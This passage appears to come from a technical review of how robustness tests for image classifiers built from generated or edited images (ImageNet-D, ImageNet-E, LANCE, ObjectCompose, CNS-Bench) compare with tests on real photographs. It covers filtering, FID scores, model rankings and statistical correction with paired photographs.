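| Generated, guidance 7.5 | 1.23 | 72.2% |
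| Generated, guidance 2.5 | 2.05 | 59.2% |
| Generated, a different prompt for every image | 2.49 | 50.9% |

Lowering the guidance strength from 7.5 to 2.5 raised diversity by two-thirds and cut the classifier's accuracy by 13 points. A robustness score on generated images can therefore depend heavily on a setting unrelated to the background or texture in the prompt. Some of the 13 points may come from wrong labels, because weaker guidance also makes images follow the prompt less closely. At a strength of 1.0, most of the images were incoherent. At 7.5, they looked well lit, saturated and professionally composed, unlike most ImageNet photographs.

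### Newer generators

Image generators newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022, may produce less varied images. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen openly available generators, released between 2022 and 2025, to make training sets with 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on real photographs. When the prompts were only class names, accuracy tended to fall as the generators got newer, even though newer generators follow prompts better. The researchers set the guidance to a low 2.0 throughout, so that setting probably doesn't explain the decline. They conclude that newer generators tend to produce a narrow range of attractive pictures.

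Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a model describe real photographs in two or three sentences and used the descriptions as prompts. Classifiers trained on the resulting images did better than those trained on images from shorter prompts, but the images clustered tightly and covered less of the variety in real photographs. Using these descriptions also made generation depend on existing photographs again, and the researchers call the method impractical for anyone who has none.

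This evidence is about training, and images that are poor for training could still make a fair test. But if a generator seldom draws some kinds of chair, a test set made with it will contain few of them. ImageNet-D's short prompts are also closer to bare class names than to detailed descriptions.

Image generation degraded texture more than shape. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers on depth maps, which record only the distance to each point, and others on patches 9 pixels wide, which show texture but no overall shape. Using generated images hurt the depth-map classifiers much less than the patch classifiers. This is a reason for caution about generated images meant to test textures, such as the 498 in ImageNet-D.

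Each generator also leaves its own marks on images. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a ResNet-50 trained to tell which generator made an image. It was right 98.94% of the time on images made with prompts from a different source. Shuffling patches of 32 by 32 pixels left accuracy at 99.43%, so small details must be enough to identify the generator. If all the images in a test set come from one generator, errors caused by its marks could look like a lack of robustness. Testers can check for this by using several recent generators, as Khan and colleagues did for GenSyn10, and seeing whether models score similarly on each.

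### Editing real photographs

Researchers can also keep the object from a real photograph and generate the background. The set then has the variety of real objects, and the backgrounds can be new.

When Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9, they decided against inpainting, which generates only the missing part of a picture to fit the rest. They feared that a network would put a removed insect back on its flower. An image meant to show only the background would then show the insect too, and a classifier that answered "insect" would wrongly seem to rely on the background. The same thing can happen whenever a generator fills in a background.

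At least three groups have built test sets by editing ImageNet photographs with diffusion models. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changes an object's background, size, position or direction. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) rewords a caption and changes the picture to match. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) keeps the object and regenerates everything around it.

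| Method | Kept from the photograph | Also needed | What determines the new background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-E | The object, and much of the scene's layout | An outline of the object | A setting for how busy it should be |
| LANCE | The layout of the whole picture | A caption | A new phrase in the caption |
| ObjectCompose | The object | An outline, and for some versions a caption | A new prompt |

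### ImageNet-E: busier backgrounds and smaller objects

ImageNet-E depends on masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the object. Li and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet-S, an existing set of annotations. To change a background, they add noise to the photograph and let a diffusion model remove it step by step. After each step they put the object back:

$$x_{t-1} = M \odot x^{o}_{t-1} + (1-M) \odot x^{b}_{t-1}$$

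Here $M$ is 1 for the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, $x^{o}$ is the original photograph with a matching amount of noise added, $x^{b}$ is the model's new version, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The model's input includes the object at every step, so it can fit the background to the object's edge.

Li and colleagues steer the model towards a busier or simpler background instead of describing the background in words, so they can make a dog's surroundings more cluttered but cannot specify a setting such as a beach. They measure how busy a scene is by adding up the strength of the picture's patterns at all scales, from broad shading to fine detail.

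ImageNet-E changes an object's size, position or direction by removing the object, filling the hole by inpainting, and blending an edited copy back in. It applies eleven changes to each of 4,352 photographs, which gives 47,872 images in 373 classes, all of them animals. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the tested networks lost.

| Network | Accuracy on originals | Control | Busier background | Object shrunk to 5% of the image | Shrunk and moved | Rotated |
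|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.69% | 1.97 | 13.35 | 21.26 | 26.46 | 25.12 |
| ViT-B | 95.38% | 0.83 | 8.43 | 14.51 | 18.82 | 14.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42% | 0.69 | 4.86 | 9.47 | 12.40 | 13.01 |
| CLIP, without training on ImageNet | 80.01% | 4.88 | 15.28 | 25.31 | 28.87 | 21.57 |

For the control, Li and colleagues added and removed noise without steering the diffusion model towards a busier scene. The ResNet-50 lost only 2 points, so the diffusion process probably explains little of its 13-point loss on busier backgrounds. The control does not cover the inpainting step, which could contribute to the losses for size, position and direction. The moved objects had already been shrunk to 5% of the image, so moving them accounts for about 5 points of the ResNet-50's loss, and shrinking them accounts for the other 21.

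ImageNet-E is also a useful check on ImageNet-D's apparent results about training methods, because only one of ImageNet-E's versions was designed to fool a model. AugMix did not help a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-D. On ImageNet-E, it reduced the accuracy loss from busier backgrounds from 13.35 points to 8.38, but reduced the loss from random backgrounds by only 0.4 points. ImageNet-D's selection of images may therefore have hidden a real but narrow benefit. Training on Stylized-ImageNet lowered the ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, but increased its accuracy loss on ImageNet-E's smallest objects from 21.26 points to 24.23.

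### LANCE: edits from reworded captions

LANCE needs no mask. Prabhu and colleagues edit a photograph in five steps:

1. An image-to-text model, BLIP-2, writes a caption of at least 20 words.
2. A language model changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background, or the type of picture (for example, from a photograph to a painting).
3. A filter removes the new caption if it changes the object named by the label.
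4. Software works backwards from the photograph to noise that would reproduce it, then runs the diffusion model forwards with the new caption. For some of the steps it reuses the original picture's attention maps, which record how regions of the picture relate to each other and to the words, so that the layout stays similar.
5. A second filter, based on CLIP, checks whether the picture changed in the way the caption did.

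Prabhu and colleagues trained a language model on about 600 examples written by GPT-3.5, then used it to produce about 35,000 reworded captions for ImageNet photographs. Given the caption "a hockey puck sitting on top of a wooden table", the model might change the table to marble or move the scene to a busy hockey arena.

The CLIP filter compares two changes by the cosine of the angle between them:

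$$\frac{\Delta_I \cdot \Delta_T}{\lVert \Delta_I \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_T \rVert}$$

where $\Delta_I$ is the change in the picture's features and $\Delta_T$ is the change in the caption's. If the caption's features move by (1, 0) and the picture's by (3, 4), the result is 0.6. Most of the picture's change then lies in a direction that the new caption did not call for.

This method can reveal associations that nobody thought to test. A ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of a dog sled, but its answer depended strongly on the breed of the dogs, which a fixed list of backgrounds would not have shown.

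LANCE does not restrict which pixels the diffusion model can change, so an edit meant for the background can also change the object. The final filter may miss this because it compares features of the whole image.

### ObjectCompose: a new background around the same object

Malik and colleagues protect the object with a mask, which a segmentation model produces from the photograph and the class name. An inpainting version of Stable Diffusion then generates the rest of the picture from a prompt. The prompt can be the class name, a BLIP-2 caption of the original photograph, or a description of a coloured or textured background.

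The need for a good mask limits which photographs can be used. The selection started with 30,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which a group of seven networks usually classified correctly. Removing images without a clear boundary between object and background, such as a tent in front of a mountain, left 15,000. The masks were accurate enough for 5,505 of those, or 11% of the validation images. As with GrabCut, camouflaged animals and cluttered scenes probably dropped out first.

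Malik and colleagues then compared their backgrounds with the edits made by the other two methods on 1,000 of these photographs. The figures are averages over seven networks trained on ImageNet.

| Version of the 1,000 photographs | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.71% | – |
| ImageNet-E, busier background | 95.19% | 2.52 |
| LANCE | 85.38% | 12.33 |
| ObjectCompose, prompt with the class name | 94.70% | 3.01 |
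| ObjectCompose, prompt from the caption | 91.08% | 6.63 |
| ObjectCompose, coloured background | 83.37% | 14.34 |
| ObjectCompose, textured background | 81.55% | 16.16 |
| ObjectCompose, adversarial background | 21.65% | 76.06 |

The caption version is a rough control, because its background is new but fits the description of the old one. Subtracting its 6.63-point drop leaves a drop of about 8 points for coloured backgrounds and 10 for textured ones. Malik and colleagues also reported only the worst of four prompts for each. On the full set of 5,505 photographs, average accuracy with the four texture prompts ranged from 80.2% to 89.0%, so a typical textured background lowers accuracy by less than the figure in the table.

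The adversarial figure is a worst case because Malik and colleagues adjusted those backgrounds until a ResNet-50 failed. That ResNet-50 scored 2.0%, while networks not used in the adjustment scored between 14% and 32%.

The choice of photographs makes a large difference. ImageNet-E's busier backgrounds lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 13.35 points on the photographs that Li and colleagues chose, but by only 3.1 points on those that Malik and colleagues used. The two groups may have used different versions of the network, but the most likely reason is that Malik and colleagues had kept photographs that were easy for networks to classify.

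Changes to the objects could account for all of LANCE's 12-point drop in accuracy, so the drop is not strong evidence that backgrounds matter. Malik and colleagues masked out everything except the object in both the originals and the LANCE images. Average accuracy was 84.35% on the originals and 71.57% on the LANCE images, a gap of 12.8 points, which is slightly larger than the gap with the backgrounds present. Malik and colleagues developed a competing method, and if they used the original photographs' masks, those masks would have cut off the edges of any object that had shifted slightly. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that LANCE altered many of the objects it was supposed to preserve.

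### Did the insect come back?

In a reverse test, Malik and colleagues masked out the object, leaving only the background. If a generator adds a second insect to the flower, classifiers should recognise the class more often from the new background than from the original. The results below are averages over seven CLIP and three DINOv2 models.

| Background, with the object masked out | CLIP | DINOv2 |
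|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.10% | 38.98% |
| From the class name | 34.59% | 54.70% |
| From the caption | 24.62% | 40.60% |
| Coloured | 6.34% | 5.46% |
| Textured | 5.98% | 5.21% |

When the prompt contained the class name, the generated background revealed the class much more often than the real one did. This supports the objection by Xiao and colleagues, at least for that kind of prompt. The outline of the missing object is unlikely to explain the difference, because the coloured backgrounds also leave the outline and models scored only about 6% on them. The generator may have added more members of the class, extended the object beyond its mask, or produced especially typical scenery. Malik and colleagues saw objects extend beyond their masks when the object was small and the prompt contained only the class name.

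Backgrounds generated from the class name can make the test easier than the original photographs. With them, the CLIP models' average accuracy on whole images rose from 77.43% to 81.59%. Malik and colleagues suggest that this may be because the generator uses CLIP's text encoder. That cannot fully explain the results on masked images, where DINOv2's accuracy rose about as much as CLIP's even though DINOv2 was trained without text.

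Leaving the class name out of the prompt avoids much of the problem, but a generator could still cause errors by adding objects of other classes. To check for this, Malik and colleagues tested a large CLIP-type model on the coloured backgrounds, where its accuracy had fallen from 95.84% to 88.33%. When they added a description of the background to each text label, accuracy recovered to 92.95%. They conclude that unwanted objects were not the cause. The label test is indirect evidence, but a look through the remaining errors supports it, since most showed confusing patterns. Some textured backgrounds also camouflaged the object, so Malik and colleagues enlarged the masks slightly to keep the edges visible.

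### What the FID scores can show

Malik and colleagues report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between ImageNet's validation photographs and several edited or generated sets, including the three parts of ImageNet-D. Small samples inflate FID, so the table gives the size of each set. These sizes assume that Malik and colleagues scored each set in full.

| Set | Images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectCompose, caption | 5,505 | 30.98 |
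| ObjectCompose, coloured | 5,505 | 31.65 |
| ObjectCompose, class name | 5,505 | 35.05 |
| ObjectCompose, textured | 5,505 | 45.11 |
| ObjectCompose, adversarial | 1,000 | 67.57 |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 3,764 | 68.99 |
| LANCE | 1,000 | 88.51 |
| ImageNet-D, materials | 573 | 120.18 |
| ImageNet-D, textures | 498 | 132.28 |

These scores are not a reliable ranking by realism, so they don't establish that ImageNet-D belongs near the bottom. They may also reflect sample size, since the largest sets have the lowest scores and the smallest have the highest. In Chen's experiment, 512 real ImageNet photographs scored 58.6, so sample size alone could explain a large part of the scores for materials and textures.

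The comparison also favors ObjectCompose because its objects come from the same validation photographs used as the reference and span 582 classes, compared with 113 in ImageNet-D. ImageNet-D's deliberately unusual places and surfaces would raise its score even if its images were real photographs. The table therefore cannot show that ImageNet-D's images look less real than ObjectCompose's.

The fairest comparison in the table is between LANCE and ObjectCompose's adversarial version, because both start from the same 1,000 photographs. LANCE's higher score suggests that its images differ more from ImageNet, which fits the evidence of altered objects.

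Li and colleagues offer a similar comparison for ImageNet-E. The FID was 50.64 when they resized objects and pasted them back, and 32.59 when they blended the objects in with the diffusion model. The objects and their sizes were presumably the same, so most of the difference probably comes from how the objects were added to the images. They also report an FID of 15.57 for ImageNet-E with random backgrounds and 34.99 for ImageNet-9. The two sets are similar in size, but ImageNet-E contains only animals while ImageNet-9 also has vehicles and instruments, so content may explain some of that gap.

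### Rendering from 3D models

None of these editing methods can show the back of an object photographed from the front. Rendering can, because it uses a complete 3D model. For example, the images in PUG, a 2023 set made with the game software Unreal Engine, vary in object size, background, camera angle and light.

Leinberger (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, used a newer version of the same software and objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. He varied the viewpoint (five options), material (six, including the original), lighting (five), background (five) and fog (on or off), which gives 1,500 possible images of each object. Two of those images can differ in exactly one factor, so a researcher can change the background without drawing a mask or risking a change to the object.

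All the models Leinberger tested did much worse on the rendered images than on photographs. DINOv2 and DINOv3 held up better than a ResNet-50, but they too had trouble with views from directly above. He also found that further training on ImageNet often made such models rely more on the background.

Dünkel and colleagues rate rendered images as realistic, while Malik and colleagues say they lack realism. The supply of 3D models is a clearer limit. Leinberger's five backgrounds are two deserts, forested hills, a living room and a basement. To add a swimming pool, he would need a 3D model of one.

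## Do results on generated images hold for photographs?

Suppose a classifier names 95% of generated animals correctly, and 85% when the same animals stand in generated snow. Its accuracy on photographs of animals in snow could still be very different, for three reasons:

- Some of the snowy pictures may not show the animal on the label, so correct answers count as errors.
- Generated pictures may be easier or harder than photographs even when there is no snow.
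- Generated snow may differ from real snow. For example, it may lie thinly on the ground and leave the animal in full view.

Dünkel and colleagues tried to address all three in CNS-Bench. They filtered out pictures of the wrong thing, moved the unaltered pictures closer to ImageNet, controlled the amount of snow, and compared their generated weather images with photographs of real weather. The set covers 100 ImageNet classes under 14 conditions. Eight are styles, such as cartoon and tattoo, and the other six are heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorms.

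### The gap without any snow

Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained classifiers on generated images and tested each one on both photographs and new images from the same generator. None of the images had a deliberately unusual background or texture.

| Source of the training images | Accuracy on new images from that source | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
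| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 94.6% | 38.9% |
| Flux-dev | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen | 97.9% | 9.9% |

They conclude that the generated classes are probably easier to tell apart than the real ones. Robustness tests usually go the other way, using generated images to test a classifier trained on photographs, and the gap may be smaller in that direction. Still, the figures show that the two kinds of image can't be treated as interchangeable.

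Blurring the test images would probably not remove the difference. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, a classifier trained to tell four generators apart was still right 100% of the time after a Gaussian blur of radius 4.

Dünkel and colleagues reduced the gap with textual inversion, which learns a new vector to represent ImageNet's version of a class in the prompt. The software repeats the generator's noise-estimation training on ImageNet photographs of a class, such as ostriches, but adjusts only this vector, not the generator's weights. Because the vector is learned from photographs, it should also avoid the ambiguity of names such as "drake".

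Dünkel and colleagues generated images of 100 ImageNet classes with and without the learned vectors. The vectors lowered the FID to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 68% to 74%. The improvement is only partial, and it makes the generated images depend on existing photographs again. Anything missing from ImageNet's photographs of ostriches, for example, may also be missing from the generated ones.

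In the finished test set, the gap is reversed. A ResNet-50 scores 91% on CNS-Bench's unaltered images, compared with 80.2% on ImageNet's validation photographs. The filtering probably explains some of the difference, and the 100 classes are easier than ImageNet as a whole. Dünkel and colleagues checked snow and cartoon style with all 1,000 classes and found lower starting accuracy but similar drops in accuracy, so the drops are more trustworthy than the accuracy levels.

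### Adding snow by degrees

In CNS-Bench, the scale $s$ controls how strongly a LoRA adapter changes the generator. The adapters are small because each one changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. A full change to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix would take a million numbers, but a 1,000-by-4 matrix and a 4-by-1,000 matrix contain only 8,000 in total.

Dünkel and colleagues trained each adapter so that the prompt for a plain class, $c$, would produce pictures more like those for the class in snow, $c_+$. The target is

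$$p_{\theta^*}(X \mid c) \propto p_\theta(X \mid c)\; p_\theta(X \mid c_+)^{\eta}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta^*$ for the adapted ones, and $\eta$ is a fixed constant. A picture becomes more likely under the new weights if the original generator would often produce it for both prompts.

Training all 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 GPU hours, and generating 420,000 images took another 350. At $2 an hour, the total cost is about $4,700, or 2.4 cents for each of the 192,168 images kept.

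A separate adapter for each class can learn how snow settles on a particular animal, but it can also learn other things the generator associates with that animal in snow, such as a sledge behind a husky. Dünkel and colleagues accept that they can't always attribute a failure to the intended condition.

Raising the scale $s$ usually strengthened the condition. An increase of 0.5 improved CLIP's match between the picture and the description of the condition in 73% of cases. The low end of the scale is very mild, since people found the condition clearly visible in only 24% of images at a scale of 1.0. That share rose to 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2.0 and 84% at 2.5.

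### Removing images that lost their object

Increasing the adapter's strength makes it destroy the object more often. Dünkel and colleagues checked about 18,000 images in snow or cartoon style, all made from pictures that a classifier had recognised before any change. At an adapter scale of 1.0, 98% of the images still clearly showed their class, but at 2.5 only 71% did. Without a filter to remove the invalid images, even a classifier that read every valid one correctly could appear to lose up to 29 points of accuracy.

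The four-part filter in CNS-Bench catches 88% of out-of-class images and wrongly removes 12% of valid ones. CLIP's text matching alone catches nearly the same share (90%) but wrongly removes 36% of valid images. An image meant to show an ostrich can match its text poorly because the ostrich is missing or because it is half buried in snow. Classifiers also tend to fail on images of half-buried ostriches, so a filter that discards these images removes evidence of their weaknesses.

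Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 valid snowy images. It scores 95% on the 700 easy ones and 30% on the 300 hard ones. Its accuracy without snow is 90%. One filter wrongly removes 140 easy and 220 hard images, or 36% of the total. Another wrongly removes 40 easy and 80 hard images, or 12%.

| Images tested | Easy | Hard | Accuracy | Apparent drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All valid images | 700 | 300 | 75.5% | 14.5 points |
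| After removing 12% | 660 | 220 | 78.8% | 11.2 points |
| After removing 36% | 560 | 80 | 86.9% | 3.1 points |

The filter that removes 36% of the images hides most of the drop in accuracy, although every image it keeps has the right label. Removing images at random would not have changed the accuracy.

The 12% rate may be too optimistic for difficult objects. Before labelling, Dünkel and colleagues removed every starting picture that had a poor CLIP match or was misclassified without an adapter. They also accepted the easiest images automatically, so people labelled only about 2,700.

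A second rule makes the finished set milder. Dünkel and colleagues kept a scene only if its pictures at all six scales, including zero, passed the filter, which left 46% of the generated images. They can therefore follow the same scenes from no snow to deep snow. But if deep snow hides an ostrich, for example, the lighter versions of that scene are removed too. The labels are good as a result of this filtering, and when people checked 300 images from the final set, they found only three that did not show the labelled class.

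The filter may also favour the models it uses. It removes an image when CLIP's or DINOv2's features indicate that the object has changed too much, so the remaining images are probably ones that such networks handle well. At the strongest scale, CLIP ViT-L/14 lost 5 points and a large DINOv2 lost 6, while a ResNet-50 lost 18. CLIP and DINOv2 may really be more robust, but ImageNet-D is better evidence for CLIP's advantage, because its selection process disadvantaged CLIP models and they still performed better.

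### Rankings that change with severity

The order of the models depends on the strength of the condition. These are average accuracies over all 14 conditions:

| Model | Scale 0 | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2.0 | Scale 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% | 87% | 86% | 81% |

CLIP ViT-B/16 ranks last in mild snow and first in deep snow, although the filter may have helped it here. Testing only in mild snow would therefore lead to a different choice of model than testing only in deep snow.

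Individual conditions also differ. In the painting style, an ordinary vision transformer (ViT) did better than the other architectures at a low scale and worse at a high one, whereas in the cartoon style the order stayed the same at every scale. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Dünkel and colleagues count two models as tied only if their one-standard-error ranges overlap. If the errors were independent, this rule would count equally good models as different about one time in six.

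They also record each image's failure point, the lowest scale at which a classifier gets it wrong. With snow, failures build up gradually, but with cartoon style many occur suddenly at a scale of 1.5. This may be because ImageNet has a "comic book" class. Labeling a cartoon lion "comic book" is defensible, but the test counts it as an error.

### Generated weather and real weather

The most direct check in the study uses OOD-CV, a collection of photographs that Zhao and colleagues published in 2022. It covers ten kinds of object and has separate test photographs for unusual pose, shape, context, texture and weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's 8,627 training images, then tested it on the weather photographs and on generated images of the same kinds of object in snow, rain and fog.

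On generated weather, accuracy stayed around 95% up to a scale of 1.5. It began to fall at 2.0, most of all in fog, but remained above the accuracy on real weather even at the strongest scales. The photographs gave these results:

| Weather | Photographs | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% | 2.8 points |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% | 5.5 points |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% | 9.9 points |
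| Type unclear | 129 | 66.7% | 4.1 points |
| All | 500 | 68.4% | 2.1 points |

With only 24 photographs of fog, the true accuracy in fog could easily be 50% or 75%. The weather types are also approximate, because OOD-CV labels all these photographs as "weather" and Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to sort them by type. The overall figure of 68.4% is reliable enough to show a large gap.

Dünkel and colleagues think the gap comes mainly from other nuisance factors in the photographs. Some show only part of the object, and others are small, noisy or of poor quality. This is plausible, and their example photographs support it, but examples cannot show how many of the roughly 27 points come from such flaws.

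Milder weather in the generated images would produce the same gap. At a scale of 1.5, people could clearly see the condition in only half of CNS-Bench's images, which may be why accuracy had barely changed at that point. The weather generated for the OOD-CV comparison may be somewhat stronger, since the adapters acted during 85% of the generation steps instead of 75%. CLIP also identified the weather in nearly all the generated images but left 129 of the 500 photographs unsorted, which is some evidence against this explanation. Still, weather can be easy to recognise without hiding much of the object, as when a few large snowflakes surround a bus.

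The gap between generated images and photographs in clear weather could also contribute. The comparison is between accuracy levels, so it doesn't show how much either kind of weather lowered accuracy. Suppose the classifier scored 80% on clear-weather photographs with the same framing and quality as the 500. Real weather would then have lowered its accuracy by about 12 points, and the other 15 points would have nothing to do with weather. To compare the weather itself, researchers could have people rate how much of each object is hidden in both sets, then compare images with equal ratings.

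### Training on generated images is a different test

Supporters of generated test sets sometimes cite training experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on ImageNet, adding either extra ImageNet photographs or generated images.

| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.60% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.40% |
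| Generated images | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

The generated images helped most on ObjectNet, whose photographs come from people's homes. Dünkel and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of CNS-Bench and ImageNet images. Its accuracy rose from 27.34% to 37.57% on ImageNet-R but fell by 2 points on ordinary ImageNet.

This is good evidence that generated images contain information useful for recognising real objects. It does not validate them as a test, because images can be useful for training without being as hard as the photographs a model will be used on, or hard for the same reasons. Stylised images, for example, are good for training for some purposes, but nobody expects accuracy on them to equal accuracy on photographs. In addition, Zhang and colleagues trained on generated images that their surrogate models had classified correctly, whereas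 ImageNet-D consists of images the surrogates got wrong.

In the table, the network trained with generated images beat the one trained with extra photographs by 17.5 points on ImageNet-D, but by only 1.3 points on ObjectNet. Anyone who compared the two training methods on ImageNet-D alone would have picked the right winner for ObjectNet but greatly overestimated its lead.

### Do generated and real sets rank models alike?

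A test with the wrong accuracy levels can still be useful for choosing between models if it puts them in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement between two orderings of $n$ models:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

Zhang and colleagues list the accuracy of ten image classifiers, three of them CLIP models, on ImageNet, ObjectNet and ImageNet-D. Their figures give these correlations with the ranking on ObjectNet:

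| Classifiers | ImageNet's ranking | ImageNet-D's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| The seven that are not CLIP models | 1.00 | 0.43 |

ImageNet-D shows the advantage of CLIP models on unusual photographs, which ordinary ImageNet accuracy does not. For the other seven models, ordinary ImageNet accuracy gives exactly the same ranking as ObjectNet, while ImageNet-D's ranking matches much less closely. Seven models is a small sample, and ImageNet-D and ObjectNet vary different properties, so perfect agreement between them would be surprising. Scores on ImageNet-D are also low, which leaves only small differences between models. Still, using ImageNet-D would have made it harder to choose among conventional classifiers for household photographs.

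Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison of rankings, using faces, in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*. They tested 24 models that judge whether two pictures show the same person, using seven sets of real photographs and twelve synthetic ones, and averaged the rank correlations over four measures of error. Their FID uses a face-recognition network instead of Inception-v3.

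| Synthetic set | FID to the real sets | Mean rank correlation with the real sets |
|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 31.6–64.2 | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | 51.9–92.0 | 0.87 |
| CemiFace | 26.1–57.9 | 0.65 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 121.7–182.2 | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | 230.0–351.5 | −0.52 |

The best two synthetic sets agreed with the real sets about as well as the real sets agreed with each other. This is a sensible standard, since no two collections of photographs give exactly the same ranking. The worst set tended to reverse the ranking. That set and SynMulti-PIE were designed for testing, while MorphFace and Vec2Face were intended for training.

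FID identified the very poor sets but not the best ones. By this measure, CemiFace is closer to the real photographs than Vec2Face is, but it ranks models less well. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore treat a low FID as necessary but not sufficient. Seven of the 24 models were trained on synthetic faces, some of them on collections also used as test sets, which may have distorted a few of the correlations.

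Smaller studies of multimodal models mostly find that models rank in the same order on generated images as on photographs, even when their accuracy differs. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) asks models which part of the world a pictured food, festival or sport belongs to. It illustrates each of 100 facts with photographs from the web, images from an older version of Google's Gemini Flash and images from a newer version.

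| Model | Photographs | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83% | 63% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 78% | 55% | 76% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68% | 47% | 67% |

Replacing the generator cut the average gap from 21.3 points to 1.7, so results from one generator may be a poor guide to results from another. CNS-Bench uses Stable Diffusion 2.0, from 2022, and newer generators might close some of its gap too. The three models rank in the same order in every column, but with only three models this would happen fairly often by chance. The pictures also show their subjects in ordinary settings.

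*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) reports the same pattern for 50 synthetic street scenes and 50 photographs. Models agreed less with human annotators on the synthetic scenes, but the models' ranking did not change. In *What's in Common?* (2025), synthetic scenes were also harder than real ones, and the gap was smaller for the weaker models. Those scenes contained odd combinations, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control, so the difficulty may have come from the content rather than how the images were made.

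*BYO-Eval* (2025) avoids that problem by comparing synthetic pictures of chess pieces with photographs of real pieces in the same positions. Most models performed similarly on the two versions. Counting chess pieces is a narrow task, but researchers could test robustness the same way, for example by comparing a generated image and a photograph of a bench in the same kind of snow.

### Correcting a generated test with a few photographs

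Researchers can use a few photographs to estimate how far results on generated images are off, then use a large generated set to make their estimate of performance on photographs more precise. This approach comes from prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. That method usually relies on a model's predictions about unlabelled real examples rather than on generated images. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), for instance, uses "synthetic data" to mean real inputs with AI-generated labels.

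Generated images need a slightly different design, because the pictures themselves are artificial. A tester could write 10,200 prompts for objects in snow, generate one picture for each, then choose 200 of the prompts at random and photograph what they describe. This gives $n = 200$ pairs of a photograph and a generated picture, and $N = 10{,}000$ unpaired generated pictures.

Let $z_i$ be 1 if the classifier is right on photograph $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $g_i$ be the same for the matching generated picture. With the estimator given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the accuracy on photographs is approximately

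$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_i - \lambda g_i\right)$$

The first sum covers the unpaired generated pictures and the second covers the pairs. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the generated pictures. With $\lambda = 0$, only the photographs count.

Suppose the classifier gets 88% of the unpaired generated pictures right. On the 200 pairs, its results are:

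| | Generated picture right | Generated picture wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph right | 136 | 4 | 140 |
| Photograph wrong | 34 | 26 | 60 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

It scores 70% on the photographs and 85% on their generated counterparts, so the generated pictures overstate its accuracy by 15 points. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected estimate is 88% − 15 points = 73%. With $\lambda = 2/3$, which is close to the best value here, it is

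$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.88 + 0.70 - \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.85 = 0.72$$

Pooling the 200 photographs with the 10,000 unpaired pictures would give an estimate of 87.6% and leave almost all the bias in place. For any fixed $\lambda$, the corrected estimate is right on average however unrealistic the generated pictures are, although a poor generator makes it less precise.

The gain in precision depends on how well the two results in a pair go together. If $r$ is the correlation between $z$ and $g$, then with the best $\lambda$ the estimate is as precise as one from

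$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}}$$

photographs alone. In the example $r$ is about 0.52, so the 200 photographs do the work of about 272, and the standard error falls from 3.2 points to 2.8. That is a modest return on more than 10,000 generated pictures. Generating more would barely help, because the limit is the weak link between each photograph and its counterpart.

Closer matching can reduce the number of real tests needed much further. *Sim2Val* (2025) applies the same idea to self-driving cars, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For one distance measure at intersections, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and 138 pairs of real and simulated drives plus 781 extra simulations gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives. A text-to-image model that receives only a short prompt is unlikely to match a photograph that closely.

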